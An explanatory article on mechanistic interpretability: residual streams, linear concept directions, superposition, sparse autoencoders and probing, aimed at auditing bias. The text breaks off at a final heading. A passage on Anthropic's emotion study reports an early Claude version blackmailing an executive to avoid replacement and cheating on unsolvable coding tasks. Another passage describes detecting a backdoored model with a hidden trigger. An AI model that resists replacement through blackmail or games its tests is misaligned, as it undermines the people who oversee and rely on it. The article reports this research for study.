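# Concept crystallisation in the inner layers of large language models, and its use in auditing bias

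## What are residual streams, directions and sparse features?

Concept crystallisation is an informal name for the way an abstract idea, such as royalty or a person's gender, takes on a stable, recognisable form inside a large language model, an AI system that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Engineers specify how a model trains but don't program these ideas in, and whatever concepts result lie somewhere among billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find them by studying a network's internal computations as well as its answers. One practical use is auditing bias. An auditor who suspects that a model for screening job applicants treats women differently can compare its answers for men and women. If gender has a findable form inside the model, the auditor could also check whether that form contributes to the decision.

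### Tokens, layers and the running vector

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96). Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "she" can pick up something from a name earlier in the sentence. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, is a small network of artificial neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what was there. Both add to it:

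new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The MLP receives the vector after attention has made its addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers affect one another through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write out what follows from the rule. After layer 20, the stream at a given position equals the original token vector plus the twenty attention outputs and twenty MLP outputs so far. (They leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that mostly just reweights the terms of that sum.)

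Layers only add to the stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. Another consequence is that none of the stream's coordinates is special. A small model has hundreds of them and a large one can have tens of thousands, but rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would give a model with identical behaviour. So there is no reason to expect a concept such as gender to sit in any particular coordinate. If the stream holds a concept in some simple form, the natural candidate is a direction, which need not line up with any coordinate.

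### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in activation space, where activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Under this hypothesis, projecting an activation onto the direction gives the strength of the concept, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activation shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. For the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The same calculation applies to real activations, which have thousands of coordinates.

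The textbook example comes from word vectors, where king − man + woman lands near queen, as if "royal" and "female" were arrows that could be added and subtracted, so the four words roughly form a parallelogram. This example makes the hypothesis look somewhat stronger than it is. *The Geometry of Concepts*, a 2024 study that looked for such shapes among a language model's features, reports that a first search found mostly noise, and that clean parallelograms appeared only after distracting dimensions were removed.

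Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have directions, from a strong version, that all of them do. The weak version has considerable support, since simple linear tools work on many models and concepts. The evidence against the strong version includes representations that lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues conclude that linearity is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. This seems right, and it means that a failed search for a direction is only weak evidence that the concept is missing.

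Directions may form because most of a network's computation consists of linear operations, so later layers can use information most easily in a linear format (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models text as the product of hidden discrete concepts, such as tense, topic and sentiment. It proves that a network trained on next-token prediction ends up with a vector that is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of those concepts. The proof assumes that the context almost completely determines the concepts, which is a strong assumption for ordinary, ambiguous prose. The theorem also covers only the final vector, from which the model computes its prediction, so it does not guarantee the same structure in the middle layers.

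### More concepts than dimensions

A nonlinear operation acts separately on each MLP neuron, but not on each coordinate of the residual stream, so individual neurons are a reasonable place to look for meaning. However, they often don't have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

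The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates this in a small network that compresses five artificial features into two dimensions and then recovers them. When the features are active most of the time, the network keeps only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, but when each feature is rarely active, it can keep all five, spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon.

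Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so for directions of length 1, a fully active feature also adds about 0.31 (cos 72°) of its strength to each neighbour's reading. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. The network can filter out much of it with a small negative offset followed by a ReLU, an operation that sets negative numbers to zero. This works as long as neighbouring features seldom occur together, which is why it matters that features are rare. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

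Superposition can therefore happen, but it is less certain that it explains the tangled representations in large language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* gives a calculation that suggests it might. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. However, Bricken and colleagues found that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition.

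Their example has one on-or-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two features. The neuron that responds to both citations and Korean is therefore a reason to look beyond single neurons, but it does not by itself show that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

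### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose superposition holds at least roughly. An activation is then a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, and the task is to find out which. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network for this purpose. Researchers run a large body of text through the language model, record the activations at one chosen spot, and train the SAE to rebuild them while the language model itself stays frozen. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of strengths f, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation x̂:

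f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

W, b and c are numbers that training adjusts, and so are the directions d₁ to dₙ, which together form the dictionary. There are usually many more of them than x has coordinates. One entry of the dictionary, with its strength f and its direction d, is a sparse feature; some papers say "latent". Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages having many features active at once, and λ sets how strongly. Penalising the number of active features directly would be ideal, but that count is flat almost everywhere, so the training algorithm would get no signal about which way to move. Researchers also hold every d at length 1. Otherwise training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without reducing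 the number of active features.

A drawback of the L1 penalty is that it also reduces the strengths of features that are present. Newer variants control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE keeps any output above a threshold learned separately for each feature.

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. Later teams applied the method to full-sized commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and developed a variant called the crosscoder, which shares one dictionary across several layers or training checkpoints.

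All the usual SAE variants forbid negative feature strengths. A direction can in principle run from "woman" at one end to "man" at the other, but Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) point out in *AbsTopK* that an ordinary SAE has to split that axis into two features or lose one side of it. An auditor who finds "the gender feature" in a standard dictionary may therefore have found only half of the axis. The alternative proposed in *AbsTopK* keeps the outputs with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign, and the paper shows one of its features going positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

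### One activation, two dictionaries

How much of a dictionary comes from the model, and how much from the training objective? A small case done by hand gives an idea. Take the activation (2, 1), and two dictionaries that both rebuild it exactly:

(2, 1) = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1), with an L1 penalty of 2 + 1 = 3

(2, 1) = 1.25·(0.6, 0.8) + 1.25·(1, 0), with an L1 penalty of 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.5

All the directions have length 1, and each version uses two features with no reconstruction error. Only the L1 penalty distinguishes them, and it is lower for the second. A TopK SAE with k = 2 has no L1 term and would score the two equally. Even if the concepts the model actually uses were the two axes, say "plural" and "animal", the L1 penalty would still favour a dictionary in which one entry blends them.

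A third dictionary might contain an entry pointing straight along the activation, roughly (0.89, 0.45), which rebuilds it alone with a strength of √5, or about 2.24. This total is lower than for either of the other dictionaries, and no set of length-1 directions can do better, because by the triangle inequality the strengths must add up to at least the length of the vector they rebuild. The L1 penalty therefore favours entries that point along common activations, so the best dictionary also depends on the corpus. If the activation (0, 1) is common too, the second dictionary will often fail to rebuild activations exactly, because (0, 1) would need a strength of −0.75 on (1, 0) and the ReLU doesn't allow negative strengths.

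Blended entries sometimes come from the data rather than from a failure of the autoencoder. In the comments under the LessWrong post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a reader worked out that a dictionary tilted away from the axes had a lower loss on the post's artificial data than one aligned with them. The reply conceded that the data's true features were not the intended ones. In a real language model, nobody knows what the true features are.

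Classical mathematics does offer conditions under which the answer is unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives one based on the "spark" of a dictionary, the smallest number of its entries that are linearly dependent. If every activation uses at most m entries and the spark exceeds 2m, then each activation has only one possible set of strengths. For example, a dictionary containing the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) has a spark of 3, because any two are independent but all three are dependent. That is enough for activations built from one entry, which need a spark above 2, but not for those built from two, which need a spark above 4. The condition guarantees unique strengths only for a dictionary that is already known. Recovering the dictionary itself requires stronger assumptions.

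*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a more practical standard. An SAE is identifiable if independent training runs with unlimited data are guaranteed to produce about the same dictionary and strengths, apart from the order and sign of the entries. SAEs in use often don't meet this standard, and researchers still disagree about what that means for the SAEs' features.

### How a feature gets its name

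Training an SAE yields features that are numbered but not named. The standard way to name them is to run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages on which each feature is most active, and ask another language model what those passages have in common. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, did this for 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open model. They processed 1.7 million sentences, kept the 16 contexts that activated each feature most strongly, and had GPT5-mini write a short description of the feature.

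Some of the descriptions are specific, such as one for the verb "click" in software instructions. Others seem to group unrelated tokens under a vague label. The description of feature 11714 is "short, standalone identifier-like tokens", and its examples include "yaml", the M in "M.V.P.", and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". Several descriptions also list double angle brackets as part of the concept. The prompt used these brackets to mark the relevant word in each passage, so GPT5-mini was almost certainly describing the researchers' highlighting.

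Such labels are also based on a feature's strongest activations, so they don't establish what the feature does at moderate strength, where most of its activations may fall.

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, started with a fixed list of 46 economic topics. They had a language model write sample texts for each topic, then assigned a feature to the topic on which it was most strongly and selectively active. This reduced a dictionary of 131,072 features for Google's Gemma 2 model to 7,278. The procedure suits an auditor who already knows which concepts matter, but it cannot find topics missing from the list. To check the labels, they asked the model for three finance or economics concepts while pushing its activations towards one topic at a time. Pushing towards "Derivatives" produced words like "option" and "straddle", and pushing towards "Governance"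 produced words like "board" and "succession". This kind of check is better evidence for a label than a plausible description, because it tests how the features affect the output.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Researchers have four basic ways to study a concept inside a model. Two read activations and two change them, and the results support quite different conclusions.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations, for instance to distinguish sentences about women from sentences about men. If it does well on new sentences, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. This does not show that the model uses the information, since later layers may ignore it, and the probe may have learned something that only correlates with the concept. A flexible enough probe can even fit noise. Barez and colleagues describe a safeguard called the control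 task, in which the researcher trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. If a probe scores 95 per cent on gender and 90 per cent on random labels, its high score is very little evidence that the activations encode gender. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent either, because it may be present in a form too complicated for that probe to detect.

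A difference-in-means direction takes even less work to compute. It is the average activation on one group of inputs minus the average on a contrasting group. The direction reflects everything that differs between the groups, so if the sentences about women mention nurses more often, the "gender" direction also partly represents nursing.

One case in the survey involves a model with a hidden trigger that switches it to harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a direction from the model's activations on a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one set and "no" in the other. The direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99 per cent on AUROC, a standard measure of how well a detector separates two groups. Their explanation is that the two internal states lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. A detector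 can therefore work very well even if its direction doesn't represent the concept its builders had in mind.

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations, or turning up a feature, while the model runs. Because steering is an intervention, a reliable change in the output shows that the direction can influence the behaviour. It does not show that the model relies on that direction in ordinary use, since strong enough steering may alter several features at once or work through a pathway that normal inputs never activate. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that steers well on one task or model may not do so on another.

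Ablation, by contrast, removes a direction from an activation by subtracting the activation's projection onto it. If the direction is (1, 0), this turns (2, 1) into (0, 1). If the behaviour then changes, the removed part was contributing to it, provided the removal did not damage other concepts. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may still hold the same information elsewhere and use that instead. So if ablating a gender direction leaves decisions unchanged, the model may still be relying on gender.

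Removing a feature is also different from removing a direction, even when the two point the same way. In the first dictionary above, the feature (1, 0) has a strength of 2, and deleting it leaves (0, 1). In the second, it has a strength of 1.25, and deleting it leaves (0.75, 1), which still has a component of 0.75 along (1, 0). A probe can therefore still detect gender easily after the gender feature has been removed.

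### What "crystallisation" refers to

"Crystallisation" is a metaphor, not an established technical term, and papers use it for largely unrelated things. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) uses it to describe how a model's random choices, such as picking a digit, settle into a narrower pattern during the later training that makes it helpful and safe. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) uses it for the way representations of legal reasoning become more compressed and aligned as models grow from 8 to 70 billion parameters. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), "terminal crystallization" refers to a legible arrangement of neurons that appears only in the last MLP of a 12-layer model. The "crystals" in *The Geometry of Concepts* are parallelograms, such as the one formed by the representations of man, woman, king and queen, not a process of formation.

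When concepts are treated as directions, "crystallisation" has two useful senses. In the depth sense, a concept crystallises when it becomes readable as a stable direction at some layer of a finished model, as successive layers add to the residual stream. In the training sense, it crystallises when such a direction appears and settles over weeks or months of training. The two are independent, so a clear gender direction at layer 15 of a finished model could have formed early or late in training.

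In both senses, stability is the hard part to establish. High probe accuracy at a single layer is not enough. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), which calls the depth sense "representation maturation", found in a study of emotions that some probes did well in very early layers but poorly when applied to later ones. This suggests that they had picked up surface cues such as sentence length. A similar problem arises across training, because the model can represent the same information in different coordinates from one saved checkpoint to the next. A probe or SAE from one checkpoint then works less well on another even if the model still represents the concept, so researchers need a way to match features between checkpoints before they can say that a direction is new.

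## Which abstract concepts have been found as directions?

Researchers have reported directions or sparse features for bugs in computer code, secrecy, inner conflict, sadness, the location of cities and 171 emotions. The strength of the evidence for each depends on which of four tests the direction passed, and most studies include only some of them.

A direction is specific if it responds to its concept and little else, and sensitive if it responds to most instances of that concept. A direction for an abstract idea should also generalise across wordings, languages and, if the model accepts them, images. Changing the direction should change the model's behaviour in the way its label predicts.

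A feature can be very specific and still miss most of its concept. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages, 950 of them about grief, in a corpus that contains 10,000 passages about grief. It misses more than 90% of the grief passages, and the usual way of naming features does not reveal them. This is the more dangerous failure for an auditor, because an inactive gender feature is not evidence that the model has failed to represent gender.

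### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Two 2023 papers started the current wave of SAE research, one by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and one by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues. Both showed that SAEs could extract features with a single recognisable meaning from language models. But the models were small, and the one Bricken and colleagues used had only one layer. Some of its features matched definite sets of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, which made their specificity easy to measure by counting. Others predicted, for example, a biology noun after "the" in a text about biology. It was not yet known whether the method would work on a large commercial model and find anything more abstract there.

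In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized model. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. (The paper dates from May 2024, but a preprint copy appeared only in May 2026.)

| Dictionary | Entries | Dead entries | Features for San Francisco |
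|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2 |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11 |

A dead entry is one that never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens. Excluding dead entries, the largest dictionary has about 12 million features. The last column shows feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a broad feature into several narrower ones that point in similar directions.

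In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals. The remaining variance, up to 35 per cent, lies outside the dictionary, so an SAE cannot help find concepts there.

The team checked that the SAE's features were not simply copies of the model's neurons. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons.

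To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues picked four features with simple meanings, one of them for the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than the one they studied, rated how well the text at about 1,000 activations of each feature matched the feature's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Nearly all the strongest activations matched, while weaker ones were more often on text about related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons for this, including interference between overlapping directions and a slightly wrong label.

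Sensitivity was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept, and the paper offers only a basic check. The team fed the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. A photograph and a Chinese sentence have no words in common, so this is good evidence that the feature generalises, although the bridge is a physical object rather than an abstract concept.

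### A feature for errors in code

A better test of abstraction is a feature from the 1M dictionary that the team first noticed in a short Python program, where it was active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt". It was also active on the same mistake in the programming languages C and Scheme, so it is not specific to Python, and inactive on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it does not respond to typing errors in general. It also responded to code with no misspelling, such as a division by zero, a text string passed to a function that needs a number, and an assertion that 1 equals 2. The only obvious thing these cases share is an error in the program.

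The steering results fit this interpretation. When the team fixed the feature at three times its normal maximum, the model read a correct program and produced an invented error message. At minus five times the maximum, it read the faulty program and produced the output of a correct one. With one version of the prompt, it also rewrote the code without the bug, though the team says this depended on the prompt's exact wording. The tests did not establish how reliably the feature activates when code contains an error, and the team suspects that many other features represent other kinds of error.

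These strengths are well outside the normal range. In the paper's best-known demonstration, the team fixed the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering this strong is weak evidence about ordinary use, so the team also ran ablations.

One of the ablation experiments used a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by the unfinished sentence "John feels". The team measured how much each feature contributed to the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". The two most influential were a feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness, which was active on the words "John feels" before the model had written anything about sadness. Ranking features by activation strength was less useful, because it put the feature for wanting to be alone first, followed by features for the word "be" in "want to be"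 and for the word "alone". The most active features in a passage are not necessarily the ones that determine the answer, so auditing a decision by looking at which features were active may be misleading.

The dictionaries also contained features for secrecy, flattery, power-seeking, deception and several kinds of social bias. The paper warns against reading much into their existence, because a model can represent lying without telling lies, and the human writing it was trained on covers all of these subjects.

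### What the dictionaries leave out

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how often it appears in the training text. The team estimates that finding a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features. The model can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining others, as when "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. A missing feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

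Templeton and colleagues think their dictionaries are probably orders of magnitude short of complete. Finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take more computing power than training Claude did. They had no independent measure of success and no principled way to decide how much reconstruction accuracy to trade for sparsity. All three dictionaries describe a single layer, but Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, found across 35 models that concepts become separable over ranges of layers.

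They also compared some features with directions made by plain subtraction, using the same few examples they had used to find the features. They could not interpret any of the subtracted directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected. But having so few examples made this a hard test for a method that relies on averages. Two years later, another Anthropic team used the same basic subtraction method with about 1,200 stories per concept.

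### 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports directions for 171 emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding". The researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, without using the emotion word or any direct synonym. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, or 205,200 in total. The researchers fed the stories back through the model, recorded the residual stream about two-thirds of the way up, and averaged the activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then computed a difference-in-means direction for each emotion by subtracting the average over all 171 emotions from that emotion's average.

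The researchers found the emotion directions without an SAE. They used stories on the same 100 topics for every emotion, so differences in topic should mostly cancel. As a further precaution, they ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the directions that explained half of the variation among the dialogues, and removed those directions from every emotion direction.

Similar emotions had similar directions. The team used principal component analysis to find the main axes along which the 171 directions differ. The first axis accounted for about 27 per cent of the variance and the second for about 14 per cent. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, the first axis had a correlation of 0.81 with ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal (how intense or activated it is). Psychologists have long used these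 two dimensions to map human emotions.

In a large collection of other documents, each direction was most active on passages that clearly involved its emotion. A stricter test used a prompt in which a user asks for advice after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and changed only the number giving the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, activity just before the reply increased along the "afraid" direction and fell along the "calm" direction.

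Causal tests showed that some of these directions affect the model's behaviour. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of trials across a set of such scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Steering had the same effects on how often the model cheated in programming tasks that it could not solve honestly.

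Stronger steering does not always produce more of the same behaviour, however. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

Anthropic describes the emotion directions as mostly local, meaning that they reflect whichever emotion matters for the text at hand, so activity along "desperate" isn't necessarily Claude's own mood. In the blackmail scenario, "desperate" first became active while the model was reading the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep the affair quiet. When Claude writes a story, the directions reflect the character's emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) therefore treats the study as evidence about emotion concepts and not about complete artificial emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that emotions in animals and people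 reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, and that the study shows nothing comparable in Claude. Anthropic says the results don't show whether the model feels anything.

### How much is already in the words?

Most of the study's geometry also appears in another company's model. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated 205,200 new stories with Claude and ran them through the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which had not been trained as an assistant. The first two axes accounted for 26.7 and 13.4 per cent of the variance, almost exactly as in Claude. The correlation with human ratings was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Hollowell counts only valence as replicated, because arousal was no longer the second axis when he recomputed the axes from the 45 rated emotions alone.

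Hollowell also looked for the single token on which each direction was most active in ordinary documents. At least 52 per cent of the directions peaked on a token with no conceptual content of its own. When the document contained the emotion word itself, the peak fell on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time. A label based on the most active token would therefore often have been wrong. The position of the peaks may partly reflect how models work, since earlier research found that they collect a sentence's sentiment at neutral positions such as punctuation.

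He also measured the geometry in Gemma's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Valence already correlated at 0.48 with human ratings there, and many of the families of similar emotions were visible. Arousal correlated at only 0.18, so the layers contribute much more to arousal than to valence.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, takes this point further by leaving out the language model. He used static word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to appear near. He represented each story by the average of its words' vectors, which discards word order and context. A different AI model wrote the stories, which covered 12 emotions, under the same ban on naming the emotion. He built a direction for each emotion using the Claude study's method and tested it on stories about new topics. The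 directions separated each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, and identified the right emotion out of 12 for 41 to 51 per cent of stories. Always guessing the most common emotion would have been right for 11 per cent.

The ban on naming the emotion is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and now faces arrest can leave out "desperate" and still contain many words that usually appear near it.

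Barenholtz found the same pattern for other concepts that researchers had decoded from language models:

| What the direction or probe predicts | Averaged word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places (share of variance explained) | 0.50–0.59 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Year of death of historical figures (share of variance explained) | 0.42–0.57 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Pain versus matched control sentences (AUROC) | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |

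The language models do better every time. For places and dates, however, most of their advantage comes from putting an item in the right country or century, which richer word associations would also make possible. Within a country, even Llama-2-7B, the better of the two models Barenholtz tested, ordered places poorly. He concludes only that reading a concept from activations can't show that language models have more than word associations, not that they lack these concepts.

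In the emotion study, only the Tylenol test, where the wording hardly changes, and the steering results withstand this objection. But steering may have a lexical explanation too. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found the same circular arrangement of emotions in three smaller models and proposes that steering works largely by changing the probabilities of individual words. As *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the idea, words typical of refusals lie in the unpleasant, low-arousal region, so steering along the valence and arousal axes changes how likely the model is to produce those words, and therefore how likely it is to refuse.

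That is plausible for refusals, which often begin with stock phrases. It is less convincing for the cheating results in Claude, because steering towards "desperate" increased cheating even in some cases where the model's written reasoning was calm, methodical and free of emotional language. The desperation direction probably affects more than vocabulary, but the evidence comes from a few scenarios in one model family.

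### Abstract nouns in models and people

None of the four tests compares a model's concept with a human one, so a direction could pass all of them and still represent a concept whose connections to other ideas are quite different from the ones people make. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) looked for such differences by repeating cognitive science experiments on 21 language models.

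The main experiment used 293 abstract nouns. For each noun, a model listed four properties, situations or associations, following the same instructions as human participants. Another model then sorted the answers into four categories: sensory and motor experience, inner states and emotion, social content, and mere verbal association. For "art", a painting would count as sensory and a feeling of awe as an inner state. The researchers then checked whether nouns that drew many emotional answers from people, for example, also drew many from the models.

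The models' answers mostly did not match people's. The best model had an average correlation of about 0.38 with the human answers, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. Models gave more verbal associations than people and fewer answers about emotions and inner states. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled humans. A second experiment with different words and categories gave nearly the same result, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.92.

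Sorting the answers takes judgement, and two authors who sorted them by hand agreed on only 69 per cent of items. But replacing the automatic labels with their own changed the average correlation by only about 0.014, far too little to explain the gap. Reframing the prompt did not close the gap either.

The models did much better when the researchers named the dimensions. When they were asked to rate nouns on scales such as colour or emotion, the best models' correlation with human ratings came within about 0.1 of the correlation between people. Chlapanis and colleagues then used SAEs on two of Google's Gemma 3 models and found features whose activity followed human ratings on sensory, social and other dimensions. Steering with a feature made the models list more properties related to its dimension.

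So a model can have a working feature for social meaning, and rate words for social meaning almost as people do, yet not draw on social meaning the way people do when it explains an abstract word freely. Finding a direction for a concept does not show that the model understands the concept as people do. This matters for words such as "fairness" or "merit", because an auditor might assume that a feature with one of these labels has the associations people have with the word.

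## At which depth does a concept take shape?

Newer studies find that concepts peak anywhere from the first few layers of a language model to the last few, depending on the concept and on what counts as having taken shape. For some kinds of concept, these studies support the common view that early layers handle word forms and grammar, middle layers hold abstract concepts, and late layers prepare the output. Much of the support for that view comes from older models such as BERT (2018). The choice of layer matters in practice because a probe or an SAE usually covers only one.

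### Rules that survive a change of vocabulary

If middle layers hold abstract concepts, the same concept expressed in completely different words should look similar there. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short word sequences that follow a pattern. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA but have no word in common. For each layer, the team trained a probe on one vocabulary to identify the pattern from what that layer added to the residual stream. They then tested the probe on the other vocabulary, where memorising which words go with which pattern would not help.

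The pattern was easiest to read in the middle layers. Over much the same range of depth in which it became easier to read, another probe got worse at identifying the visible word. The main model was Qwen3-8B, and the team reports the same overall result for four others.

The team also tested whether later computation depends on these layers. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the additions made by later layers changed. Skipping a middle layer tended to cause the biggest changes. In Gemma 3 12B, they ranked the attention heads, the parallel units in a layer's attention part, by whether each seemed to combine information or merely preserve it. Accuracy on maths problems fell fastest when they removed the combining heads first, and slowest when they removed the preserving heads first.

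This is good evidence for a middle stage in this kind of task. But the scores behind the ranking came from only ten maths questions per model, and they measured the size of each head's output, not its direction. ABBA is also abstract only in the fairly limited sense that it doesn't depend on particular words, and it is very different from concepts like "credibility" or "gender".

### Feature geometry and reserved entries

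*The Geometry of Concepts* gives less direct evidence. It treats the directions of all the SAE features at one layer as a cloud of points and measures how the cloud's variance divides among its main axes. In the small model Gemma 2 2B, the variance falls off roughly as a power of the axis's rank, with an exponent of −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24. The hundredth axis therefore has about 33 per cent as much variance as the first at layer 0, but only about 11 per cent at layer 12. This means that the middle layer's features are concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the other two layers.

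The paper says only that this "may hint" at a bottleneck where the model compresses information into high-level abstractions. Even that may be too strong. The fall-off was much weaker in the model's own activations than in the SAE features, so some of it could come from the SAEs. The paper's observations about early layers are easier to interpret. Many features there correspond to a single token, and at layer 0 the main difference between pairs of words was their length.

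In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared how easily they could attach a concept to one feature at different layers. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on facts about 1,000 invented people. They then trained an SAE with six reserved features, one for each kind of fact, such as employer, university or birth city, and penalised it when a question did not activate the matching feature.

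The right entry was the most active for 24 per cent of test questions at layer 0 and for all of them at layer 6. With question wordings that the SAE had not seen in training, this fell to 17 per cent at layer 0, which is what guessing among six entries would give, and 91 per cent at layer 6. The team also tried to change the model's answer by adding the direction of a different entry. For a question about someone's date of birth, adding the "university" direction could make the model name that person's university instead. Such swaps worked 4 per cent of the time at layer 0 and 85 per cent at layer 6.

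The supervision produced these tidy entries. An ordinary SAE trained on the same model spread each kind of fact over hundreds or thousands of features at every layer, including layer 6. So the study shows that a clean feature can be built from information in the middle layers, but not that the model has such a feature of its own. Layer 0 is also a fairly weak baseline, because the activations come from the end of the question, and only one layer has moved information there from the words before it.

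### From input to output

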